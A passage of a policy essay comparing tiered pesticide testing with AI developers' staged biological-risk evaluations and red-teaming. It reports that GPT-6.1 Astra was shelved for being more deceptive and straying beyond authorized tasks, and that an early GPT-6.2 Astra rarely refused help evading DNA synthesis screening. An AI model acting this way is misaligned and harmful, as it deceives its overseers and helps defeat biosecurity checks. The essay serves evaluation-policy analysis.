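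Endangered plants do not get the same assurance. A 20 percent loss of growth in Tier I does not trigger Tier II, although the species' no-effect level may be much lower than the dose tested. The tests also mostly use crops to represent wild plants, which may be more sensitive. In 2001 EPA and its Canadian counterpart proposed a four-tier scheme with more species, partly because plant species respond so differently to the same chemical.

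Weedkillers start at Tier II because they are already known to harm plants. Tier III consists of field studies, which EPA may require case by case when the effects in earlier tests exceed the same percentages. The company must consult EPA on the protocol before designing a field study.

### Why the first tier exaggerates

Tier I tests and exposure estimates overstate the danger on purpose, since a first filter can afford false alarms much better than misses.

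A harsh test also makes a good result more informative. If plants survive the highest rate that a label allows, they should survive all the lower ones, so a laboratory needs to test only one dose. This assumes that smaller doses do less harm, which some toxicologists dispute for chemicals that act like hormones. A bad result is much less informative, because wildlife may never encounter such a dose. Failing Tier I therefore doesn't prove that a product is dangerous, and the company has a legitimate argument for further testing.

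Later tiers replace these worst-case assumptions with measurements. Levine and colleagues give the example of a mesocosm, an artificial pond or similar enclosure that contains a whole community of plants and animals. In a mesocosm, the pesticide breaks down or sinks into the mud as it would outdoors. Researchers can see whether insect numbers recover after a spray, and whether fish suffer because their food has died. Models can also make an assessment more realistic. A refined assessment might estimate a 1 percent chance that a herbicide will affect neighboring plants, whereas a simple quotient would only show whether the herbicide falls above or below a threshold.

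More realistic tests can be less sensitive. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may struggle to run enough mesocosms to detect an effect. Suppose a company treats three ponds and leaves three untreated, and the number of mayflies naturally varies by a third from pond to pond. The study could easily miss the effect of a pesticide that killed a quarter of the mayflies. A laboratory test with hundreds of mayflies in identical tanks would probably catch it. A field study that finds no effect therefore does not always deserve more weight than a laboratory test that finds harm, even though the field study comes from a higher tier.

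A company can avoid the next tier by reducing exposure. In the pond example, an unsprayed strip along the bank that cut the peak from 20 to 4 micrograms per liter would lower the quotient to 0.04, just below the level for endangered species. The strip may be cheaper than a field study and would protect the pond sooner, but it works only if growers follow the label, as the law requires.

### Bees

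Bees need a longer series of tests because a colony can suffer in ways that no test on single bees will show. It may lose many foragers and recover, or it may fail although few bees die outright, because they stop finding their way home or raise fewer young. EPA, Health Canada and California's pesticide regulator published joint guidance on this in 2014, and EPA (2016) followed it with instructions to staff on which studies to consider. The full procedure has these steps:

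1. **Tier I: individual bees in the laboratory.** In the basic test, each bee receives a single dose on its body, and the laboratory finds the dose that kills half of them. EPA combines the laboratory results with high-end estimates of exposure.
2. **A better estimate of exposure.** If Tier I suggests a risk, EPA or the company can propose more information about how people will use the product, or ways to limit exposure. EPA then recalculates the risk.
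3. **Tier II: semi-field studies.** If the concern remains, researchers expose colonies under partly controlled conditions, such as a mesh tunnel over a treated crop.
4. **Tier III: full-field studies.** Colonies forage freely around treated fields, where they can also find untreated flowers and encounter bad weather and disease.

The binding regulations contain a simpler, older version. For most outdoor uses, Part 158 requires only the contact test on adult bees, which is one reason screening can miss harm to a colony. EPA also requires a test of residues on leaves if the dose that kills half the bees is below 11 micrograms per bee (the upper end of EPA's "moderately toxic" category) and bees are likely to encounter the product. This test measures how long treated leaves remain poisonous as they weather.

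Suppose the lethal dose is 5 micrograms. If sprayed leaves become safe within a few hours, a label that allows spraying only in the evening may be enough. If they stay poisonous for days, the company may have to run a field test, because Part 158 requires one when residues show "extended" toxicity, though it does not define how long that is. Part 158 also requires a field test if other evidence points to harm to colonies, or if studies on other insects suggest effects on breeding or behavior.

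The middle step, the semi-field study, is not in the Part 158 table and rests on guidance. EPA can revise its 2016 instructions without public notice, whereas changing the 25 percent trigger for plants would take a formal rulemaking. Guidance can keep up with the science, but it gives a company less certainty about what a result will lead to and gives beekeepers weaker grounds to object if EPA decides not to ask for the next study.

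### The hormone program that stalled

In 1996 Congress ordered EPA to screen all pesticides for estrogen-like effects in people. EPA created the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program in 1998 and extended it to cover male hormones, thyroid hormones and wildlife. Tier 1 uses 11 tests, five on cells or tissues and six on live animals, to look for any sign that a chemical interacts with these hormones. Tier 2 determines whether the interaction causes harm, and at what dose. EPA aimed to avoid putting harmless chemicals through Tier 2.

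EPA sent the first Tier 1 orders in 2009, thirteen years after the law. Cowles and Dix (2015), in *News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program*, counted 762 orders to the makers of 67 chemicals. Fifteen of the chemicals dropped out. Eight were pesticides that were canceled, and seven were inert ingredients whose makers opted out, most of them by choosing not to sell to the pesticide market.

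EPA released results for the remaining 52 in 2015. According to EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP) Tier 1 Assessments*, 20 showed no sign of interacting with hormones. Another 14 showed signs of it, but EPA already had enough information to conclude that they posed no risk. It referred the other 18 to Tier 2 and named the next tests for each. Thirteen needed a breeding study in medaka, a small fish, five needed a study of tadpole development, and four needed a study of thyroid effects in young rats. One of the 18 also needed a special study of adult males.

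By early 2021, EPA had issued no orders for the wildlife tests, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA’s Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021). It had ordered human health studies for two pesticides and was still waiting for the data. It had also drawn up a second list of 109 chemicals for Tier 1 but had issued no orders for them, although Congress had asked for 25 a year. Meanwhile, the number of registered pesticides had grown from 890 to 1,315.

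A lack of funding explains only part of the delay. Congress gave the program about $7.5 million in fiscal year 2021, which by the agency's estimate could have paid for at least seven full-time staff, but the program had only about four. One employee told the inspectors that previous leaders had instructed staff to act as if the program had lost its entire budget.

People still had some protection during the stall. EPA also looks for hormone effects in its ordinary reviews, and between 1999 and 2009 it regulated 79 of 1,095 pesticides because of them. Since soon after 1998, it has also required an updated breeding study in rats for every new conventional pesticide. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023) explains that this is the same study as the Tier 2 test for estrogen and male hormones in people, so a company that has submitted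 it, or an accepted equivalent, does not need Tier 1 for those hormones. The requirement in effect made a conditional Tier 2 test compulsory for new pesticides.

Older pesticides were the larger problem. Of 403 cases still awaiting a decision in 2023, 317 lacked an adequate breeding study. EPA sorted those 317 into three groups by the results of automated cell tests and computer models: 30 that showed hormonal activity (Group 1), 126 that had no results (Group 2), and 161 that showed no activity (Group 3).

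EPA planned to demand data on Group 1 in the spring of 2024. According to EPA (2025), it sent the demands for 24 chemicals that autumn, shortly before it settled a lawsuit over the program. EPA has moved more slowly on Groups 2 and 3. Its *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* lists one demand for data as of March 31, 2026, for the fungicide tolclofos-methyl. EPA intends to deal with the other chemicals during their scheduled reviews, so they are not necessarily overdue.

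Follow-up on wildlife effects has been the weakest. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Update* (2023) closed the agency's review of human effects for all 52 chemicals on the first list. It still recommended more wildlife testing for 17 of them, but left the matter to future updates. EPA's web page on the 2015 results, last updated in July 2026, still describes the Tier 2 tests as ones EPA will require. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EDSP Near Term Strategies for Implementation* (2024) attributed the program's reduced scope to a workload that had overwhelmed its resources and generally supported EPA's new priorities.

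### What keeps the tests moving

The plant rules and the hormone program both have two main tiers and a basis for moving from the first to the second. In the plant rules, EPA fixed the trigger before it saw the data, so anyone who can read a growth chart can check whether duckweed has lost half its growth. For hormones, EPA weighed all the evidence on each chemical under guidance from 2011. After the 2015 results came in, EPA's leaders had staff reassess the data using a different method that had not had public or scientific review. The draft reassessment concluded that no wildlife tests were necessary after all.

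Weighing the evidence can be reasonable, since 11 tests can easily give conflicting results. The problem was that EPA changed the method afterward and applied it only to the 17 chemicals it had flagged for wildlife testing, not to the 35 it had cleared. This reassessment could remove tests from the list but never add any. The inspectors had warned EPA in 2011 to settle its criteria before any data arrived.

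A standard protocol also prevents disputes over study design. Two laboratories that follow the same published method should get comparable results, and a company cannot easily choose a design that hides a problem. Most higher-tier studies, however, have no standard method. Levine and colleagues, whose lead author worked for the pesticide maker Monsanto, complain that companies may pay for a large study only to learn that EPA finds the design unsuitable. They recommend that both sides agree on the design beforehand. That would help, but a negotiated design needs more scrutiny than a standard one, because the company paying for the study has helped choose what the study can detect.

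It also helps if the rules name the next test, so that a bad result leads to a specific task. The hormone program shows that naming the tests is not enough. EPA had named the tests for all 18 chemicals in 2015 and had published methods for most of them.

The program had no consequence for leaving the tests undone. A company that wants to register a new weedkiller cannot submit a complete application without the Tier II plant tests, so it loses sales for every month it delays. The withdrawal of 15 chemicals suggests that the first hormone orders had a similar effect on companies with existing products. When EPA demands data on a registered pesticide, the company can supply them, cite existing studies or ask for a waiver. If it does none of these, EPA can suspend the registration. But the companies selling the 17 chemicals awaiting wildlife tests had not been ordered to do those tests, so they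 could keep selling while EPA decided whether to send an order.

A rule for products already on sale therefore has to work even if the regulator delays or the company refuses to test. It could require the company to submit Tier II data by a fixed date after a bad Tier I result, even if no official has ordered the test, and limit the product's use if the company misses that deadline.

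## Staged evaluations of frontier models compared with testing tiers

Companies that build frontier models also run cheap tests on every new model and keep the most expensive ones for models that worry them. They have mostly not adopted anything like the 25 percent trigger for plants, which lets a company know in advance which result will lead to which test. Developers' tests for biological weapons risk are the best comparison with pesticide testing, because they range from quiz questions to weeks of work in a real laboratory.

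### The three main frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, treats known weapons and new ones separately. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, gives the two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts that even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

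OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly separates a High level, which concerns help for novices with known threats, from a Critical level, which includes help for experts with new ones. Its design is the closest of the three to pesticide tiers. OpenAI sets indicator scores in advance for automated "scalable evaluations", and "deep dives" add evidence such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. But a high score does not make a deep dive compulsory, because a group of OpenAI staff reviews the results and decides whether it needs one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

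Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered this an improvement but found that the framework still relied on Google's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

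Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the first system card under the new version, the company now puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

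### Question sets and longer tasks

The cheapest test is a set of questions. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model answers multiple-choice questions that include images, and its score is the share it gets right. Specialists have to write the questions, but a developer can then run them on every version of a model at little cost. Experts who took the test averaged 0.221. Anthropic considers a score at or above that notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58.

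OpenAI uses similar tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists evaluations of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and knowledge relevant to biological risk.

Anthropic runs some of its evaluations on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual safeguards, because refusals would make the model look less capable than it is. Pesticide laboratories similarly start by testing the active ingredient alone.

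Longer tasks give the model tools and hours to work. Two of Anthropic's tasks, developed with three outside organizations, test whether the model can plan the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. An independent grading scheme is harder to build for these tasks than for multiple-choice questions. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two tasks, both above the 0.80 threshold for a notable score.

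Another task uses unpublished data on RNA. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a measured score, but is not told what the score measures. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. It gets two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics grades the results on the same scale as those of 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Dyno told these people to spend no more than two to three hours on the task.

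Anthropic has two benchmarks for this test, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score. Mythos 5.1's average score exceeded the lower benchmark for both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human score.

Mythos 5.1 passed at least one benchmark on four of its five automated biology evaluations. Under the plant rules, a comparable result would require the company to run a specific Tier II test. The Mythos 5.1 results did not trigger a specific test, because Anthropic runs its automated and human tests in parallel and then weighs the results together. Anthropic describes the automated results as necessary but not sufficient for a decision.

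As a rule of thumb, Anthropic may skip the most expensive tests for a model that does not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. For example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research partly because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation in that area. This saves a lot of work, but it makes the decision to run these tests depend on a comparison with the company's own earlier models. If Anthropic has underestimated the danger of its strongest model, it will probably underestimate the danger of weaker ones too.

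### Tests with people

Expert red-teaming is slower and more open-ended. Specialists in biological or chemical defense try to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. They rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights that few experts in the world could provide), and they rate the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3.

The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1's help a median score of 2, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third scored it 0. This wide disagreement suggests that the result depends heavily on who uses the model and how. Fish tests don't have this problem because different laboratories can usually agree on whether a fish has died.

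Anthropic also ran an exercise that came closer to the definition of CB-2. It paired five PhD biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which reports came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

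Anthropic and the organization that ran the exercise agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, but Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. The red-teamers had found that the model rarely produced new ideas, was too optimistic about its plans, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Both conclusions can be true because defending a crop is a different problem from developing a weapon. However, five teams are too few to settle how much the specialists' knowledge still matters. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, urged Anthropic to expand its tests with people and work with third parties on new tests for CB-2.

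An uplift trial measures how much better people do with a model than without it, or with a newer model than with an older one. It doesn't have to involve laboratory work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included two biology trials, and *Section 2* reports an average of 4.3 critical failures with that model, compared with 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. But a written plan can omit the practical skills that make laboratory work difficult, so the most realistic trials have people carry out the work in a laboratory.

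The four kinds of test line up only loosely with those for pesticides:

| Test of a model | Result | Main cost | Closest pesticide test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Share of correct answers | Writing the questions | Single-dose test on plants |
| Longer task | Score against a fixed mark or human scores | Hours of computing, and people for comparison | Test at several doses |
| Expert red-teaming | Ratings of the help and the plan | Specialists' time | No close equivalent |
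| Uplift trial | Difference between two groups of people | Up to weeks of work by many people | Field study with untreated plots |

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience in the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

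All participants first had four hours of training in using the models. They then worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. They attended 37 sessions on average, or more than 22,000 hours in total across all participants.

The five tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus, and measure RNA. The virus was harmless, and researchers use it to deliver gene therapy. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

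The group with AI could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other group, which could still use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial and their statistical plan before they learned who was in which group.

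The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people succeeded, the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

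The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7 percent against 62.5 percent. But comparing only the people who stayed is less reliable, because the two groups may have lost different kinds of people. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on the cell task.

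Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group got through each step except the final step of assembling DNA. The models seem to have helped people start and make progress more than they helped them finish.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and that the probability of any benefit was about 86 percent. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

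The trial's main weakness was its size. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, which was far too optimistic. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, even with a one-sided test, they would have needed about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had. The mesocosm study, with three ponds in each group, was also too small.

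### What the trial can show about newer models

By late 2026 every model in the trial was out of date. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available to them only in the last few weeks of the trial. The upper limit of 2.62 on the average benefit therefore applies to those models when used by novices with four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

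The results for the internet group will last longer because they do not depend on any AI model. They give a rough idea of how often novices succeed without one. A new trial would still need its own internet group, since its recruits might be more skilled, but researchers could use these rates to choose a sensible size for it.

The trial also showed that a model could beat experts on virology questions without making novices much more likely to complete the work. In pesticide terms, the question sets overestimated the danger, as a first-tier test should. It would be unsafe to assume that they still overestimate it as much. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Better models may make fewer such mistakes, and people are getting more practice at using them.

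The results are much less informative about CB-2, because that threshold concerns what a skilled, well-funded team could do. They are also limited evidence about CB-1, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish.

Hong and colleagues published their paper 180 days after the last session. A pesticide company can wait that long for a field study because the molecule does not change during the study. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, so even researchers who began a trial on the day of release would have had little time to report results before the next model arrived.

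A shorter trial could help if its tasks were neither too easy nor too hard. About 55 percent of the internet group succeeded at growing cells. From that rate, a trial with about 70 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 75 percent. It would provide less evidence about the whole process of making a virus, but developers could run it on successive models and compare the results. They would gain more time by starting the trial before a model is released.

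### No common unit of dose

EPA can calculate a risk quotient because it measures exposure and toxicity in the same units, such as micrograms per liter. Nobody has found an equivalent for AI. Neither of the obvious measures of exposure, the time a person spends with a model and the amount of text it processes, reliably predicts the effect. In the trial, people who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73).

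Tests of a model's own work give a slightly clearer picture. In an extended version of the RNA task, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 24 hours instead of two, twice as many tokens, and eight graded reports by an earlier model. Its results improved on every measure. This is a little like testing a chemical at a second, higher dose, but Anthropic changed three things at once, so we can't tell which helped. Testing several time limits with everything else held constant would produce a curve showing how performance changes with time, much like a chemical's dose-response curve.

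Without a common unit, a developer also cannot set a safety margin like the tenfold one in EPA's trigger for life-cycle tests on fish. A developer can decide to act when a model reaches 80 percent on a task, but it cannot calculate how far that score is from the ability to help someone cause a catastrophe.

Changes to the tests also make it harder to compare models. Anthropic updated the Virology Capabilities Test in 2026 so that newer models could spend more effort on each question. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. The order reversed on the new version, where Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic reasonably does not consider these differences meaningful, but a trigger set at 0.57 would have applied only to Opus 5 on the old version and only to Mythos 5 on the new one.

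The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Pesticide regulators also revise their methods and triggers, but a published trigger applies to every company until the regulator changes it.

### When every model fails the screen

A first tier is useful only if some products pass it. Researchers call a test saturated when models do so well that it no longer separates them. On the updated virology test, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all scored between 0.55 and 0.59, around two and a half times the expert average. A frontier model is now almost certain to score above that average.

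A saturated test can still be useful for smaller models and for open-weight ones, which are generally some months behind the strongest models. For the strongest models, regulators could copy the rule that testing of weedkillers starts at Tier II. A frontier model would go straight to longer tasks and tests with people, and its developer would not get credit for running a screen with a predictable result.

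Developers are already replacing some tests. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order, because the automatic grader may reject some workable designs and accept others that would fail biologically. The test is not saturated, since Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, but a low score from such a grader is not very reassuring.

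*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some of OpenAI's newer tests. Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent methods for problems in computational biology, and grades the methods for originality as well as accuracy. In a third test, the model tries to carry out laboratory work in a simulation, using harmless organisms.

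These tests are harder to saturate and measure abilities closer to those that matter for new weapons. However, OpenAI labels all three exploratory. Such a test can inform a decision, but it cannot work as a trigger until the developer decides what score would be worrying and how it will respond.

### How results have affected releases

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

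In November it made the same judgment about Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Teams used the model in 16-hour exercises, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made subtle errors of judgment, such as overestimating how new an idea was.

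Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wrote that such calls come down to "vibes", and asked what higher number would have changed the decision. His complaint is fair, and Anthropic could address it by turning the feasibility score and the estimate of working days into triggers. For example, it might commit to a laboratory trial with experts if any report scored 5 or more for feasibility. The estimate of working days is currently only the graders' guess, and would be more convincing if some teams did the exercise without the model.

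The judgment mattered less for release because Anthropic had already limited who could use the model's full abilities in biology. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same model under different names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This arrangement resembles restricted use for pesticides.

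OpenAI's tests have delayed at least one model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

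The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of its own tests. It provides little evidence about the staged tests for biological weapons, because the reported problem was the model's behavior, not what it could help people do. Toxicology has no real counterpart to a test of whether a model follows instructions.

OpenAI's handling of cyber capabilities looks more like a move from one tier to the next, because a worrying early result led to further tests, which then led to conditions on the release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on early results, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI ran more evaluations, and by September 1 its *Path to Astra* had confirmed the rating and called for stronger safeguards.

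Testing can also change the model. The biosecurity organization SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, about three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological ability. But with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in getting around DNA safety checks. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test.

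An AI developer can fix a flawed model in a few days, which a pesticide company cannot do with a toxic molecule. This is a great advantage, but after a fix, some of the earlier test results may no longer apply to the product on sale. A rule for staged testing would have to specify which tests a developer must repeat after such a change.

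## When a screening test misses a hazard

A pesticide that passes the first-tier test for a given harm is not tested for that harm again, so any hazard the test missed is still there when the product goes on sale. The tiered system therefore depends on its first-tier tests, which are the cheapest and crudest.

### The arithmetic of two tiers

Suppose 1,000 products are awaiting approval and 50 of them are hazardous. A cheap screen catches 90 percent of hazards and wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless products, so it sends 330 products to a second test, 45 hazardous and 285 harmless. The second test catches 80 percent of hazards and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless products. If its errors are unrelated to the screen's, it catches 36 of the 45 hazards and wrongly flags about 29 of the 285 harmless products.

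Fourteen hazards reach the market because the screen misses five and the second test misses nine. Even a perfect second test would not catch the first five, because they never reach it.

The regulator could instead give every product the second test, or give every product both tests and treat either alarm as a reason to investigate:

| Policy | Second tests | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms |
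|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second test only after an alarm | 330 | 36 | 14 | about 29 |
| Second test for every product | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 95 |
| Both tests for every product, either alarm counts | 1,000 | 49 | 1 | about 352 |

Compared with running the second test on every chemical, tiering avoids 670 second tests and about 66 false alarms but misses four more hazards. At €150,000 a test, roughly the price of the 28-day study and reproductive screening under REACH, catching those four would cost about €100 million, or €25 million each. That is far too much to spend on finding a mild skin irritant, but it could be well worth spending to find a persistent poison in drinking water.

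Under the third policy, a hazard goes undetected only if both tests miss it. If their errors are independent, they both miss 10 percent of 20 percent of the hazards, or 2 percent. But if the second test misses every hazard that the screen misses, the miss rate stays at 10 percent and the 1,000 extra tests find no additional hazards.

Shared weaknesses do less damage when a product must fail the screen to reach the second test. The screen then misses only hazards that the second test would also have missed, and the system catches 40 hazards instead of 36. The worst arrangement is a second test that is good at detecting exactly the hazards the screen misses. Products with those hazards pass the screen and never reach the second test, so the system catches 35. Pesticide testing for bees has come close to this arrangement.

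### Neonicotinoids and wild bees

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that a plant absorbs and carries through its tissues. A coating on the seed can protect the growing crop, but some of the chemical ends up in the pollen and nectar.

When companies introduced neonicotinoids in the late 1990s, the first tier of testing for bees consisted mainly of short tests on individual honeybees. *Risks of neonicotinoid insecticides to honeybees* reports that laboratories put the pesticide on the bee's body or fed it to the bee in sugar solution, and that regulators looked at long-term effects only in higher tiers, case by case. Regulators had designed the scheme for sprays. *Effects of Insecticides and Microbiological Contaminants on Apis mellifera Health* explains that they assumed bees would encounter a pesticide only around the time of spraying and only on the treated crop. Seed coatings break the assumption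 about timing because bees may take in a little of the chemical with every meal while the crop flowers, and dust from coated seeds can also blow onto other plants.

The short tests could show that neonicotinoids kill bees at a high enough dose, but they were much less useful for finding out what smaller doses do over weeks. *Breaking the cycle* (Fisher, Tadei and colleagues, 2023) lists poorer learning and control of the colony's temperature among the effects that a count of dead bees will miss. Many pesticides get only these first-tier tests, which can also reveal little about reproduction because they use single workers, most of which are sterile.

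EPA's records suggest which tests would add the most information. *A retrospective analysis of honey bee (Apis mellifera) pesticide toxicity data* (Farruggia, Garber and colleagues, 2022) compared hundreds of studies that companies had submitted. Results from the contact and feeding tests on adult bees were strongly correlated (0.74), so running both may add less information than it appears to. Chemicals with low toxicity to adults could still poison larvae, and repeated doses killed larvae at lower daily amounts than a single dose did. But the studies that met the researchers' criteria included 412 single-dose contact tests on adults and only 76 repeat-dose tests on adults.

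A trial in southern Sweden showed what the honeybee tests could miss. *The environmental risks of neonicotinoid pesticides* describes how researchers chose 16 fields of oilseed rape at least four kilometers apart and paired them by landscape. They randomly assigned one field in each pair to be sown with seed coated with the neonicotinoid clothianidin. They placed six bumblebee colonies and 27 cocoons of a solitary mason bee species beside every field.

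The mason bees nested at six of the eight untreated fields and at none of the treated ones. If the coating had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 64 chance that all six nesting sites were the untreated field in their pair. Bumblebee colonies beside the treated fields grew less and produced fewer offspring. Honeybee colonies at the same fields showed no significant effect, so even a full field study could have missed the harm to the other bees if it had used only honeybees.

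The trial used only eight pairs of fields, and the coating also contained a second insecticide. *Review of field and monitoring studies* reports that nectar from the treated fields contained 6.7 to 16 nanograms of clothianidin per gram, compared with a maximum of 1.1 in a study of winter oilseed rape. The trial may therefore exaggerate the harm at a typical field. But farmers commonly used the coating, so bees also encountered it outside the experiment.

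Evidence from England covers a much larger area but is less direct. *Impacts of neonicotinoid use on long-term population changes in wild bees* compared records of 62 species with estimates of where farmers had sown treated oilseed rape. Species were more likely to disappear from areas with higher exposure. The link was three times as strong for the 34 species that feed on oilseed rape as for the 28 that do not, which would be expected if the coating were responsible. The losses were typically small, and the study did not find that neonicotinoids had wiped out any species nationally.

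British farmers began sowing the treated seed in 2002. As late as 2014, no first-tier result had required research on how neonicotinoids affected wild bee populations, and according to *An update of the Worldwide Integrated Assessment (WIA) on systemic insecticides*, nothing was known about those effects.

### The industry's reply

Pesticide companies complain more about false alarms than about missed hazards. Brain and Forbes (2024), a toxicologist at the pesticide maker Syngenta and a university dean, give an example from EPA's endangered species reviews. The first two steps cleared 3 percent of 1,835 species for the insecticides chlorpyrifos and malathion, and 21 percent for diazinon. One reason is that the first step compares maps of farmland with maps of where each species may live, and some of those ranges cover nearly half the land in the contiguous United States.

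A screen that clears so few species saves almost no work, whereas the screen in the example cleared 670 of 1,000 products. In *Tiered Risk Assessment, Best Available Data, And Why It Matters To Agriculture*, Brain also objects that EPA rarely goes beyond screening in these reviews and bases restrictions on the screening results. Growers may have to give up land or change how they spray because of a risk that a better study would have ruled out. The criticism is fair, because false alarms do little harm only if somebody runs the next test, and Brain and Forbes report that the agencies lack the staff to do so.

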